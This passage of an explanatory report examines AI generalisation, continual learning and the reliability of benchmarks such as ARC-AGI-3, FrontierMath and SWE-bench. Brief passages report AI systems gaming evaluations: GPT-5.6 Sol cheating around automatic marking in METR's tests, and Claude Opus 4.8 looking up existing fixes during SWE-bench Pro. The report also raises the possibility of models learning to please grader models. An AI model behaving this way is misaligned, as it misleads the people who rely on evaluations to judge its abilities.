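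Astra also learned the games quickly. On 96% of levels, at maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the median person who finished the level. On average, it used about half as many. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. ARC Prize considers Astra a meaningful step towards generalisation but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

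Chollet reviewed that statement before ARC Prize published it. According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, he had said in the spring that any rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 would be real progress towards AGI. The previous year, Chollet (2025) had written in the abstract of a talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization". These opinions are consistent, since the newer models were also trained extensively in reasoning. But it is now out of date to quote him as saying that language models have made no progress on unfamiliar problems.

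The scores count the actions an agent takes in a game but not what it practised before release, which matters by Chollet's own measure. Developers have known the format since ARC Prize previewed it in 2025, and they can make any number of similar games for training. If they did, the test games were more familiar to the models than to the human players.

Scores from cheaper models suggest that skill at one kind of ARC puzzle doesn't necessarily carry over to another. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2 and 72.4% on ARC-AGI-3. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Some of this difference may come from the harness, since ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* includes results from both.

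### Familiar problems with small changes

Another way to test generalisation is to alter problems that models already solve. For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), researchers at Apple turned 100 school arithmetic questions into templates and generated new versions with different names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse on these, and much worse when the researchers added an irrelevant remark. In one question, someone picks kiwis over several days, and five of them are smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total. Such remarks reduced accuracy by about 17% for OpenAI's o1-preview and by as much as 65% for the weakest model.

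Desi Ivanova and colleagues replied that many of the drops in accuracy from new names and numbers were small enough to be due to chance, and that the new numbers tended to be larger, which makes the arithmetic harder. These are good objections to the first result, but they don't explain the errors on the kiwi problem.

Apple researchers followed this with *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made steadily larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The models solved small versions but failed completely beyond a certain size, even when the researchers gave them the method. Alex Lawsen replied that the largest versions needed more text than the models could produce, and that some of the river-crossing puzzles in the same paper had no solution.

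Lawsen was right that solutions for the largest towers were too long to fit within the models' output limit. A tower of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 discs take 32,767. But some models were already failing at around ten discs, which take only 1,023 moves and would have fitted within the limit. Occasional slips could account for much of this failure. A model that got each move right 99.9% of the time, and never repaired an error, would complete ten discs on about 36% of attempts and twelve discs on less than 2%. So the collapse may have more to do with reliability over long sequences than with unfamiliar problems.

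Both papers tested models that are now old, but the trouble Rabanser and colleagues found with reworded instructions suggests that newer models still have some of this weakness. More encouragingly, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's training data ended. However, the game is a sequel, and the training data probably included a lot about the original, so the challenge was closer to an altered problem than to a new one.

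### From checkable work to everything else

A program can mark every test described so far, so developers can train models on millions of similar problems. It is harder to tell whether this training also makes models better at work that no program can mark, such as advising a client or editing a film.

Some of what a model learns from mathematics should carry over to other fields. Practising mathematics teaches it to break a problem into parts, notice contradictions and abandon an approach that isn't working, and a lawyer needs these habits too. Developers can also use a second model to grade essays or legal advice against written criteria, which makes such work partly checkable. But the first model may learn to get high marks from the grader without doing the work well. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests suggests this might happen easily, since the model looked for ways around even automatic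 marking.

The evidence on Astra is mixed. Niko Grupen of the legal AI company Harvey said it handled legal work like a discerning lawyer, separating documents from established facts and pointing out unsupported assumptions, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. His praise appeared in OpenAI's announcement, so it deserves limited weight. Astra scored much lower on office tasks and workflows than on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. These scores aren't on the same scale, but they show that a system can play unfamiliar games almost perfectly and still fail at many ordinary office tasks.

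A cleaner test would be to further train a copy of a model on only checkable problems, then have experts compare its work with the original's on uncheckable tasks without knowing which model produced which. Products such as Astra can't provide this comparison because their developers change the data, the size of the model and several kinds of training at once. An improvement in legal writing might come from practice at mathematics or simply from practice at legal writing.

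### How much data people need

LeCun supports his view that text carries too little information about the world by comparing a model's training data with what a small child sees. By the age of four a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second. The total is

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 MB ≈ 115 TB

or nearly twice the roughly 60 TB of text used to train a large language model. On this estimate the child has received more data than the model, and all of it concerns the physical world.

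Megabytes are a crude measure of what anyone can learn, though. Most of what a child sees in one second is nearly identical to what she saw the second before. Blind children receive almost none of this visual data and still learn to talk and reason. If the comparison is restricted to language, the model gets about 100,000 times as many words as a child. At about six bytes a word, 60 TB is around ten trillion words, while a child hears perhaps 100 million by the age of 13.

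LeCun's other argument compares self-driving cars with learner drivers. When Elon Musk claimed that superintelligence had arrived, LeCun replied on 22 November 2026 that no car could yet drive itself everywhere, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive with 20 hours of practice. NDTV (2026) quotes a user who answered that "the 17 year old had 17 years of training". Another user pointed out that driverless taxis already carry paying passengers.

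The reply that a learner driver draws on 17 years of earlier experience is correct. At LeCun's figure of 2 megabytes a second, 20 hours of lessons provide 144 gigabytes of data, while 17 years of waking life provide about 490 terabytes, or 3,400 times as much. By the first lesson, the learner knows that objects persist when hidden, that wet surfaces are slippery and that a child may follow a ball into the road.

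But this is close to LeCun's own view, since he wants machines to learn first by watching the world and then pick up driving in a few hours. His critics are right that 20 hours is a misleading measure of how much experience people need, but people can reuse their earlier experience for a great many new tasks, and models given billions of hours of driving data have had trouble doing the same. The driving example is weaker evidence about office work, where training on text gives a model a better start than it has in driving.

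### The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs

The best evidence that models can do more than repeat their training comes from mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow in three dimensions always have well-behaved solutions. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that an academic working on a rival proof suggested the model might have drawn on his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies.

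On 6 October OpenAI released more than 700 further papers by the model. They included a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that a human who had done this would have won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in the subject. Some of the other papers later needed correction or withdrawal (Roberts, *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*).

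The full Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. It concerns the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers for which the sum itself does not converge. Riemann proposed in 1859 that, apart from the negative even integers, the function equals zero only where the real part of s is ½. If so, mathematicians can estimate much more exactly how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with an internal version of Claude in about six weeks.

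He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain Lean and its main library of mathematics, certified it the next day. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two tools confirmed that the theorem matched the library's own statement of the hypothesis, and that separate programs then checked the proof. Confirming the match matters because a valid proof may prove something slightly different from what its author intended. The checkers also established that the proof used no extra unproven assumptions, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no error, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

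| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The classical Riemann hypothesis is true | Certified by several independent proof-checking programs |
| The proof extends to a generalised version for related functions | Claimed by Alpöge; the reported certificate covers the classical version |
| The proof meets the Clay Institute's conditions | Undecided; the rules require publication, at least two years and general acceptance |
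| Mathematicians understand why the proof works | Not yet, and Alpöge says he doesn't understand all of it himself |
| Claude did most of the final work | Alpöge's account, which the software can't check |

The public record of independent checking is much clearer for the Riemann proof than for the Navier–Stokes results. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* treats OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution as successful and reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger one on the same day as the Riemann proof.

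Alpöge says that he directed the search towards a promising approach and that Claude then went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. Steven Strogatz of Cornell compared them to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse, in a report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. Alpöge works for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and he announced the proof in the week the company sold shares to the public. All of this is reason for caution about how much Claude could have done without him, though it does not affect whether the proof is correct.

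### How broadly these abilities extend

A model couldn't have found the Riemann proof by remembering one, because nobody had published one. (Alessandro Masullo, who works independently, had privately shown other mathematicians an unfinished proof, but it takes a completely different approach.) The result also surprised experts. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. So, at least in mathematics, it is no longer reasonable to say that language models can only solve problems much like those they have seen.

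It is less clear how new the ideas in the proof are. Tao said in March that the problem was prized partly because a solution seemed to require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. The proof may contain one of these, but it is too long and rough for anyone to tell yet. This is a sign of uneven ability, because Claude produced an argument that a program could verify, but an explanation that helps people understand the result, which no program can verify, is still largely missing.

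Chollet's 2019 paper distinguishes between handling surprises within a broad category of tasks and handling them in any field. The proofs are strong evidence of the first ability but weak evidence of the second, because in mathematics answers can be checked perfectly and practice is endless. OpenAI also says it spent millions of dollars on computing for the Millennium problems. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

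Researchers call this mix of strong and weak abilities jaggedness, and specific examples of it tend to become outdated. In July 2026, Alberto asked in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* how a model that worked on famous mathematical problems could score 7.8% on games that most people can manage. The harness, the software around the model, partly explained the low score, and two months later a new model had beaten the games. LeCun's example of the learner driver may also become outdated.

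However, sceptics can reply that developers close each gap by working on it, and that a generally intelligent system wouldn't need them to. The best test of this is how models perform on a new kind of problem before anyone can train for it. ARC-AGI-3 provided such a test in March 2026, and the best models failed it, though the harness made them look worse than they were. Astra and its successors have not yet faced such a test. ARC Prize is considering a new benchmark for open-ended innovation, and the first results on it would be better evidence of generalisation than any further gains on ARC-AGI-3.

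## Whether systems can learn on the job

The agents that beat ARC-AGI-3 worked out each game in a single session, whereas an employee keeps learning for months. Suppose a building firm hires Nadia to run its accounts. In her first week she asks where everything is. After six months she knows that one supplier often bills twice, that the owner likes to hear bad news by phone, and that the invoices one site manager marks as urgent can usually wait. She has forgotten most individual invoices, but she works faster and spots wrong figures sooner, and she could not write down everything that makes her suspicious.

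If the firm had instead used an agent with fixed weights and a folder of saved notes, its weights would be unchanged after six months. This weakness is why Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a zero for memory storage. The folder may contain the facts about the supplier and the owner, and unlike Nadia's memory, it can hold every invoice word for word. But the agent loses anything that wasn't saved there. It is like a capable temp who starts afresh every morning with an excellent handover file, and researchers disagree about how much of Nadia's value such a file can capture.

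### Why updating the weights is hard

A developer could try to train the model on each week's work. But many of a network's abilities depend on the same weights, so an adjustment that makes the model better at this firm's invoices can make it worse at something else, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Research in 1989 showed that training a network on one task after another could overwrite what it had learned first, according to *Continual Learning Exam* (2026).

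One remedy is replay, in which developers mix examples of the old tasks with the new ones. Another, from 2017, penalises changes to important weights. Training then minimises

error on the new task + λ Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

where wᵢ is the current value of a weight, wᵢ* is its value before the new training, and Fᵢ estimates how much the old tasks depend on it. With a large λ the network keeps its old skills but learns little. With a small λ it learns quickly and forgets. No single setting suits everything Nadia learns, because a new tax rate should replace the old one completely, while a new client shouldn't change how she treats the existing ones.

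Networks can also lose the ability to learn. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023) trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of image apart. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a much simpler linear network. The later tasks were no harder, but the network had become worse at learning, which researchers call loss of plasticity.

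The same team, which includes Richard Sutton, proposed a fix called continual backpropagation. Ordinary training starts with random weights, whose variety helps a network find useful features, but over time many units (the network's small processing elements) stop contributing much. Continual backpropagation tracks how useful each unit is and regularly resets a small fraction of the least useful ones to random values. In Dohare and colleagues' *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, only methods that kept adding variety in this way preserved plasticity indefinitely. However, the networks tested were far smaller than a language model, and preserving plasticity may not stop a network from forgetting what it learned earlier.

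Feedback at work is also scarce. Suppose that phoning a supplier before disputing a bill raises the chance of a settlement from 50% to 55%. A learner who saw only whether each dispute was settled would need about 1,560 disputes with a phone call and 1,560 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. At five disputes a week, that would take 12 years. Nadia learns faster because a supplier tells her that he resented the formal letter. A language model can read the same complaint, but reinforcement learning that rewards only the outcome does not use it.

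It may also be unclear which action caused a result. A client who leaves in June may be reacting to a price rise in January, a rude email in March or a cheaper rival. Nadia can ask him, or draw on what she knows about people. Training that rewards or penalises a whole attempt, which Karpathy criticised, will often reinforce or discourage the wrong actions unless it has many similar cases to average over.

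### Long contexts and written notes

Developers can avoid these problems by leaving the weights unchanged and keeping the full record of the work in the context window. A standard language model compares each token with every earlier one, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. If a context covers about a week of work, as Todd estimated, six months would take 26 times as much text and 26², or 676, times as many comparisons. Other designs need less computation, so it need not grow that fast. But models also use long records imperfectly. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) found in *Continual Learning Bench* that even models with the full record in context relied too much on recent cases and too little on relevant older ones.

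The usual alternative is to save notes after each task and search them for similar meanings when a new task arrives. Each step can go wrong. The model may see one duplicate bill and write that the supplier always bills twice. A search about a cement delivery may miss the note because it never mentions cement. The note may also stay in the folder after the supplier fixes its billing system. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) argue that testing an agent on its first day is not enough, because even if its weights stay the same, its behaviour can change as it compresses its history, retrieves from a growing store and revises old facts.

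*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) shows that notes can both help and mislead AI agents. The agents kept all their knowledge in a directory of files, and each of seven runs cleared between 34 and all 183 of the available levels. When the agents moved to a new level, they tended to carry over the rule they had learned but not the program they had written to establish it. Out-of-date notes also made them worse at later levels, until the researchers fixed the problem.

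Notes can also do harm when they are true but irrelevant. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), agents repaired code of several recurring kinds, and advice learned on one kind sometimes hurt their work on another. Keeping a separate store of notes for each kind, with everything else unchanged, raised the average score from 0.713 to 0.816 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a further test with 27 random task orders, the agent with separate stores scored 0.063 higher than the one with a shared store and 0.055 higher than one that never updated its memory, so the shared store was slightly worse than no updates.

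### Training on experience

Periodic fine-tuning puts some of this experience into the weights. The developer collects several weeks of the agent's work, selects the examples that went well or that people corrected, and trains a copy of the model on them. The developer checks that the copy has kept its old skills before deploying it. To reduce forgetting and cost, developers often freeze the original weights and train a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. Each client could have its own adapter, which would also keep one client's information from reaching another.

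A month of one firm's accounts provides few examples, though. Pooling records from a thousand firms provides many more, but from these a model mostly learns general bookkeeping rather than this owner's habits. A developer with a lot of new data can also retrain the whole model from scratch, which avoids forgetting and loss of plasticity but costs far too much to do for each client.

In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) updated an agent's weights more frequently, training it on its experience while it was in use. This led to better transfer and less forgetting than in-context learning. This shows that updating weights during use can work, but they tested it on only one adversarial task.

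The model can also produce its own training material. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, SEAL, developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. An inner loop updates the model, and an outer loop teaches the model to write better updates.

In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes out some of its implications, a text the researchers call a self-edit. Given a policy that receipts over £50 need a signature, for example, it might write that the firm can't yet pay an unsigned £70 hotel bill. The researchers train an adapter on the self-edit, then test the updated model on questions about the passage without showing it the passage. In the outer loop, they compare several self-edits and train the model to write more like those that led to better answers. This raised accuracy from 33.5% to 47.0%, and the model's self-edits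 worked better than text from GPT-4.1, a much larger model.

They also tested SEAL on easier puzzles from the original ARC collection, using a Llama model with one billion parameters (weights). In each self-edit, the model chose how to create extra examples, such as by rotating or reflecting the grids, and picked settings such as how fast to learn. It practised on 11 puzzles, with 15 self-edits for each. The researchers then gave it eight new puzzles and five attempts at each. The trained model's self-edits led to a correct answer on 29 of the 40 attempts (72.5%), compared with 20% for self-edits from the untrained model. In-context learning alone produced no correct answers.

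The improvement is large, but it comes from only eight puzzles, which the researchers chose because a good enough update could solve them. Each attempt also started from the same model, so the puzzles did not test whether learning accumulates. When the researchers taught a model one passage after another, it accumulated updates but gradually became worse at answering questions about the earlier passages. SEAL also needs questions with known answers to judge which self-edits work, and an accounts office rarely has suitable ones ready when its policies change.

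### Measuring what experience adds

An agent that does well in its sixth month may have learned a lot, or it may have been just as good on its first day. To separate the two, Asawa and colleagues run the same system twice on each series of problems. In one run it keeps its experience, and in the other it starts afresh on every problem. They then calculate

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

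using average scores. If a system averages 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, it has gained 0.15 of a possible 0.60, or 25%.

Their benchmark has six series with a total of 301 problems. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The column names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns, so some of what the agent has learned becomes false. In other series, the agent fixes 19 problems in one codebase, forecasts furniture sales, or plays poker against an opponent with fixed weaknesses.

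| Model | Gain with full record in context | Gain with a notepad the model keeps | Gain with other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% | Claude Code 23.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% | Mem0 20.2%, Codex 14.6%, ACE 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% | Not tested |

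Every system gained from experience, so models with fixed weights can learn something at work. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full record beats dedicated memory systems. It did beat ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons and cost more than any other system. But Mem0, which extracts and retrieves facts automatically, did as well as the full record with the same model, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained more from its notepad than from the full record. The margins of error are several points wide. On the public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, where the figures differ slightly, Mem0 leads GPT-5.4's full record by 22.4% to 18.9%. The full record also has an advantage in series this short, which it would lose over six months.

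The top system improved clearly at forecasting sales and mapping radio channels, but hardly at all at poker, medical studies or fixing the codebase. The codebase result matters most to employers, because programming is the work they most often give to agents. The researchers also saw agents stick to early mistakes even after feedback showed that the agents were wrong. It is hard to say how far these systems are from matching Nadia, because Snorkel AI was still preparing a human baseline in late November 2026. A person might not gain anywhere near 100% either. The leaderboard at that time listed no model newer than Claude Opus 4.7.

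Whether memory appears to help can depend on the order of the tasks. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of task series. In a compositional series, solutions to earlier tasks are useful parts of the solutions to later ones. For example, an agent might write a function to read dates and later need it to sort invoices. A naive series does not guarantee this overlap. The table gives the average accuracy on programming tasks, as collected in Wizwand's *Code Generation on CodeEval-Pro BigCodeBench-Lite-Pro and HumanEval-Pro (1st Pass)*.

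| System | Compositional series | Naive series |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct (apparently the baseline without memory) | 44.8 | 44.8 |
| MemProbe (the researchers' own system) | 66.7 | 43.1 |
| ExpRAG | 62.5 | 39.6 |
| ReMem | 58.3 | 41.7 |
| DC-RS | 48.6 | 35.4 |
| LangMem | 44.4 | 39.6 |
| Mem0 | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| AWM | 39.6 | 44.5 |

The best memory system gained almost 22 points when earlier work was useful later, but on the naive series every memory system did slightly or considerably worse than the baseline. Results on simulated science experiments were also weak. MemProbe beat the baseline by about two points in the naive series, while two other systems fell about five points below it, according to Wizwand's *Agent Task Performance on AgentBoard ScienceWorld Naive Stream*.

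Nadia's work probably resembles the compositional series more closely, since the same suppliers and forms keep coming back. But she can also tell when an old case is irrelevant to a new one, which the memory systems often seem unable to do.

Tests from later in 2026 are more encouraging about memory. *SCLATE* (2026) tested ten models over 30 simulated workdays in different harnesses. For every model, every memory set-up beat the same harness without memory. No memory system was best for all the models, and adding a separate system to a harness's built-in memory lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons. Claude Haiku 4.5, using built-in memory, scored 59.8% in one harness but only 46.0% in another. The higher-scoring harness had tools for managing saved skills and made the agent verify its work.

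*ContinualSkillBench* (2026) compares agents that work through 100 related tasks in order, saving and revising skills, with agents that do each task separately. Working in order generally helps, but the benefit varies widely between models and fields. The researchers have commented that stronger models benefit more reliably from maintaining a set of skills. If so, some of the problems with notes may shrink as models improve, even without a new way of learning.

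*Continual Learning Exam* comes closest to office work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks for 89 kinds of job, each with five assignments that build on one another. In one, an engineer compares versions of a chip design, diagnoses a fault, repairs it, gets security approval and writes a notice for customers. An agent keeps its notes throughout but must pass each assignment to reach the next. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness, passed 47.7% of assignments and finished 23.3% of tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 33.2% of assignments.

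These scores understate how often agents pass the assignments they attempt, because a task ends at the first failure and the agent gets no credit for the assignments it never reaches. Claude Opus 5 finished 28 tasks and failed one assignment in each of the other 92, so it passed 286 of the 378 assignments it attempted, or 76%. To pass an assignment, an agent must meet all of its criteria, of which there are 27 on average.

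The exam's results are also weaker evidence of learning than its name suggests. In one version of the test, agents that failed an assignment were told what kind of mistake they had made and given a second attempt. The median gain across 17 combinations of model and harness was 5.3 percentage points. But a second attempt can help even an agent that remembers nothing from earlier assignments. Unlike Asawa and colleagues, the researchers did not compare agents with and without notes, so the scores combine learning with ordinary ability.

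### Patel's dilemma

In December 2025, Dwarkesh Patel cited AI models' lack of continual learning to challenge people who expected AGI soon. AI companies were paying for practice versions of web browsers and spreadsheets to train their models on. Patel argued that either AGI is not near or models will soon learn on the job, in which case this training is pointless because they will learn to use a spreadsheet program at work, as people do.

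Patel gave the example of a biologist who had to decide whether dots on slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her this was a standard image classification problem. Patel replied that people are valuable workers because nobody has to build a training programme for every small part of their job. Nadia's job has hundreds of such parts, and many exist only at her firm.

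The first half of the dilemma is weak, because training in advance can pay off before a better learner arrives. If spreadsheet training costs $20 million and earns an extra $2 million a month, it pays for itself in ten months, so it is worth buying even if a company expects a much better learner in two years. The training would also remain useful after that. If the new system needed 40 hours to learn a spreadsheet program and a company ran 100,000 copies, teaching the skill once would save about four million hours of practice. Patel accepted that it was efficient to teach common tools once, but thought people underestimated how much of most jobs is specific to one company. That is a good reason to want continual learning, but it means that spending on spreadsheet training is weak evidence of when continual learning will arrive.

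Another reply, which Ryan Greenblatt made to Patel's earlier essay, is that learning from few examples is a matter of degree, so learning on the job is not something models either do or fail to do. If an agent needed 100 times as much experience as Nadia, one firm would take 50 years to teach it what she learns in six months. But a thousand copies at a thousand firms would gather 500 years of experience in that time, and the developer could use their pooled records to train an excellent general bookkeeper if the firms allowed it. This training would still teach each copy little about its own firm's owner.

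The reply also doesn't show that the wait will be short. If the amount of experience an agent needs fell by half every year, closing a hundredfold gap with Nadia would take about 6.6 years (log₂ 100), which is within the five to ten years Patel allowed in December 2025. Anyone who treats learning as a matter of degree still has to estimate how large the gap is and how fast it is shrinking, and the 2026 benchmarks can't provide those estimates without human scores.

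In-context learning may be enough for an agent to learn on the job without changing its weights. If its owner gave it ten 50-word comments every working day, six months of comments would total about 62,500 words, which would fit in many current context windows. Memory helped every model in *SCLATE*, and GPT-6 Astra mastered unfamiliar games once its harness preserved its reasoning. Good notes may therefore be enough for jobs in which people can put most of the lessons into words.

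This reply is weaker for skills that people can't easily describe. Patel's video editor learns how long a pause can last before it stops being funny, and writing that down as a rule would probably not help the next editor much. An agent could store hundreds of examples instead, but it would have to find the right ones and notice what they have in common. The results on naive task series and out-of-date notes suggest that agents can't yet do this dependably, although those tests mostly involve programming and games rather than taste.

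The second half of the dilemma also assumes today's limits will last. A system that can't learn a job the way Nadia does might still help researchers invent one that can, which is why Patel changed his mind in November 2026.

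## What beaten benchmarks show about real work

AI models have scored near the maximum on one hard test after another, even though they cannot learn a job over six months. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between systems. People who expect AGI soon see saturation as a sign that the remaining gaps will close quickly, because models have taken only months to beat tests that researchers expected to last for years. Sceptics see it as a sign that the tests measured the wrong thing, because a model can get nearly full marks and still be unable to do most jobs.

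Each side can be partly right, because a higher score may reflect a real gain in ability and still be a poor guide to paid work.

### How FrontierMath fell

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems in Tier 4, the hardest level. GPT-5 Pro later solved 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 88% on a corrected version. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the same version. It then solved the last problem that no other AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Few forecasters had expected this. At one point, traders on Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave a 4% chance of a score of 90% or more by the end of 2026.

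OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems, along with their solutions. If it had trained its models on them, the models should do better on those 28 than on the 20 that Epoch AI kept back. But Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 and 55% of the 20, though with so few problems the difference is not statistically significant. Astra missed only one problem at first, so it must have solved nearly all of those that Epoch AI kept back.

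The corrected version was needed because Epoch AI had found errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems across all levels, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026). Correcting them raised scores, so the 5% and the 97.6% come from slightly different tests. But the errors explain little of the rise. Even if they had caused every correct answer on the flawed problems to be marked wrong, a model that scored 5% would have scored only about 9% without them.

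### How a score can mislead

The best-documented faults are in programming benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in 2024, has 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. A model receives the unfixed code and a description of a bug or missing feature, and it writes a fix. Hidden tests then check the fix. OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

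One reason was that the tests rejected correct answers. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests required a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned, so a model could fix the bug correctly and still fail because it chose another name. The faulty problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model that solved only the other problems would score about 84%. The best score at the time was already 80.9%.

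The other reason was contamination, meaning that the answers were in the training data. The problems come from public code that many developers use for training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some original fixes. Gemini did so for one problem when given only the problem's identification number. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them its reasoning drew on the release notes of a later version of the software. Together, the two faults let a model that remembers the unstated function name pass a test that a better programmer who has never seen the name would fail.

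Tests of expert knowledge have had similar problems. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions that specialists wrote to be extremely difficult. FutureHouse, a research non-profit, estimated in 2025 that about 29% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers conflicted with published research.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, then withdrew the recommendation a few months later. The top score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Another audit, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, estimates that 15% to 24% are unsolvable. Some of the hidden tests check for details that the instructions leave out, while others are so lax that incomplete fixes pass. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80%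 must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, and those passes are weak evidence that it programs well.

Models also looked up the answers. Hyrax (2026) describes how Cursor, which makes programming tools, analysed Claude Opus 4.8's results on SWE-bench Pro. In 63% of its successes, the model had found the existing fix in the project's history or on the web. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the test because of such copying. But when Cursor blocked access to the fixes, the model's score fell only from 87.1% to 73.0%. The tasks where it had looked up the fix accounted for about 55 points of its original score, and it lost only 14 points, so it could apparently have passed about three-quarters of them anyway.

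Training aimed at a test's format is harder to detect because it doesn't require anyone to leak a question. A developer can collect thousands of other programming problems with hidden tests and reward a model whenever its code passes. The model may get better at programming, but it also practises guessing what hidden tests check, and it isn't rewarded for making code easy for other people to read and maintain. Keeping the real questions secret doesn't prevent this kind of training, so practice on similar games could also have helped models on ARC-AGI-3.

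Partial credit can make an agent look closer to finishing its work than it is. GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, includes credit for partly completed tasks. Another model's 20.6% counts only tasks completed in full, so the two scores can't be used to tell which model is better.

A fairer comparison uses both measures for the same model, as Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* does for 122 professional tasks. The leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scores 77.4% but passes only 45.9% of the tasks. If each pass earned full marks, the model averaged about 58% on the tasks it failed. An employer who has to find and repair the missing 42% may save some time, or may find it quicker to start again. The ranking also depends on the measure, since Astra is ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 on score but behind it on passes.

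### Commissioned work

The Remote Labor Index avoids many of these problems by using real commissions and human judges. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 projects, including product animations, floor plans, video advertisements and data analysis, mostly from freelancers on the website Upwork. On average, the projects took people 29 hours and cost about $630, although half took less than 11.5 hours.

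An agent receives the client's brief and accompanying files. Human evaluators compare its work with what the freelancer delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the freelancer's and acceptable to a reasonable client.

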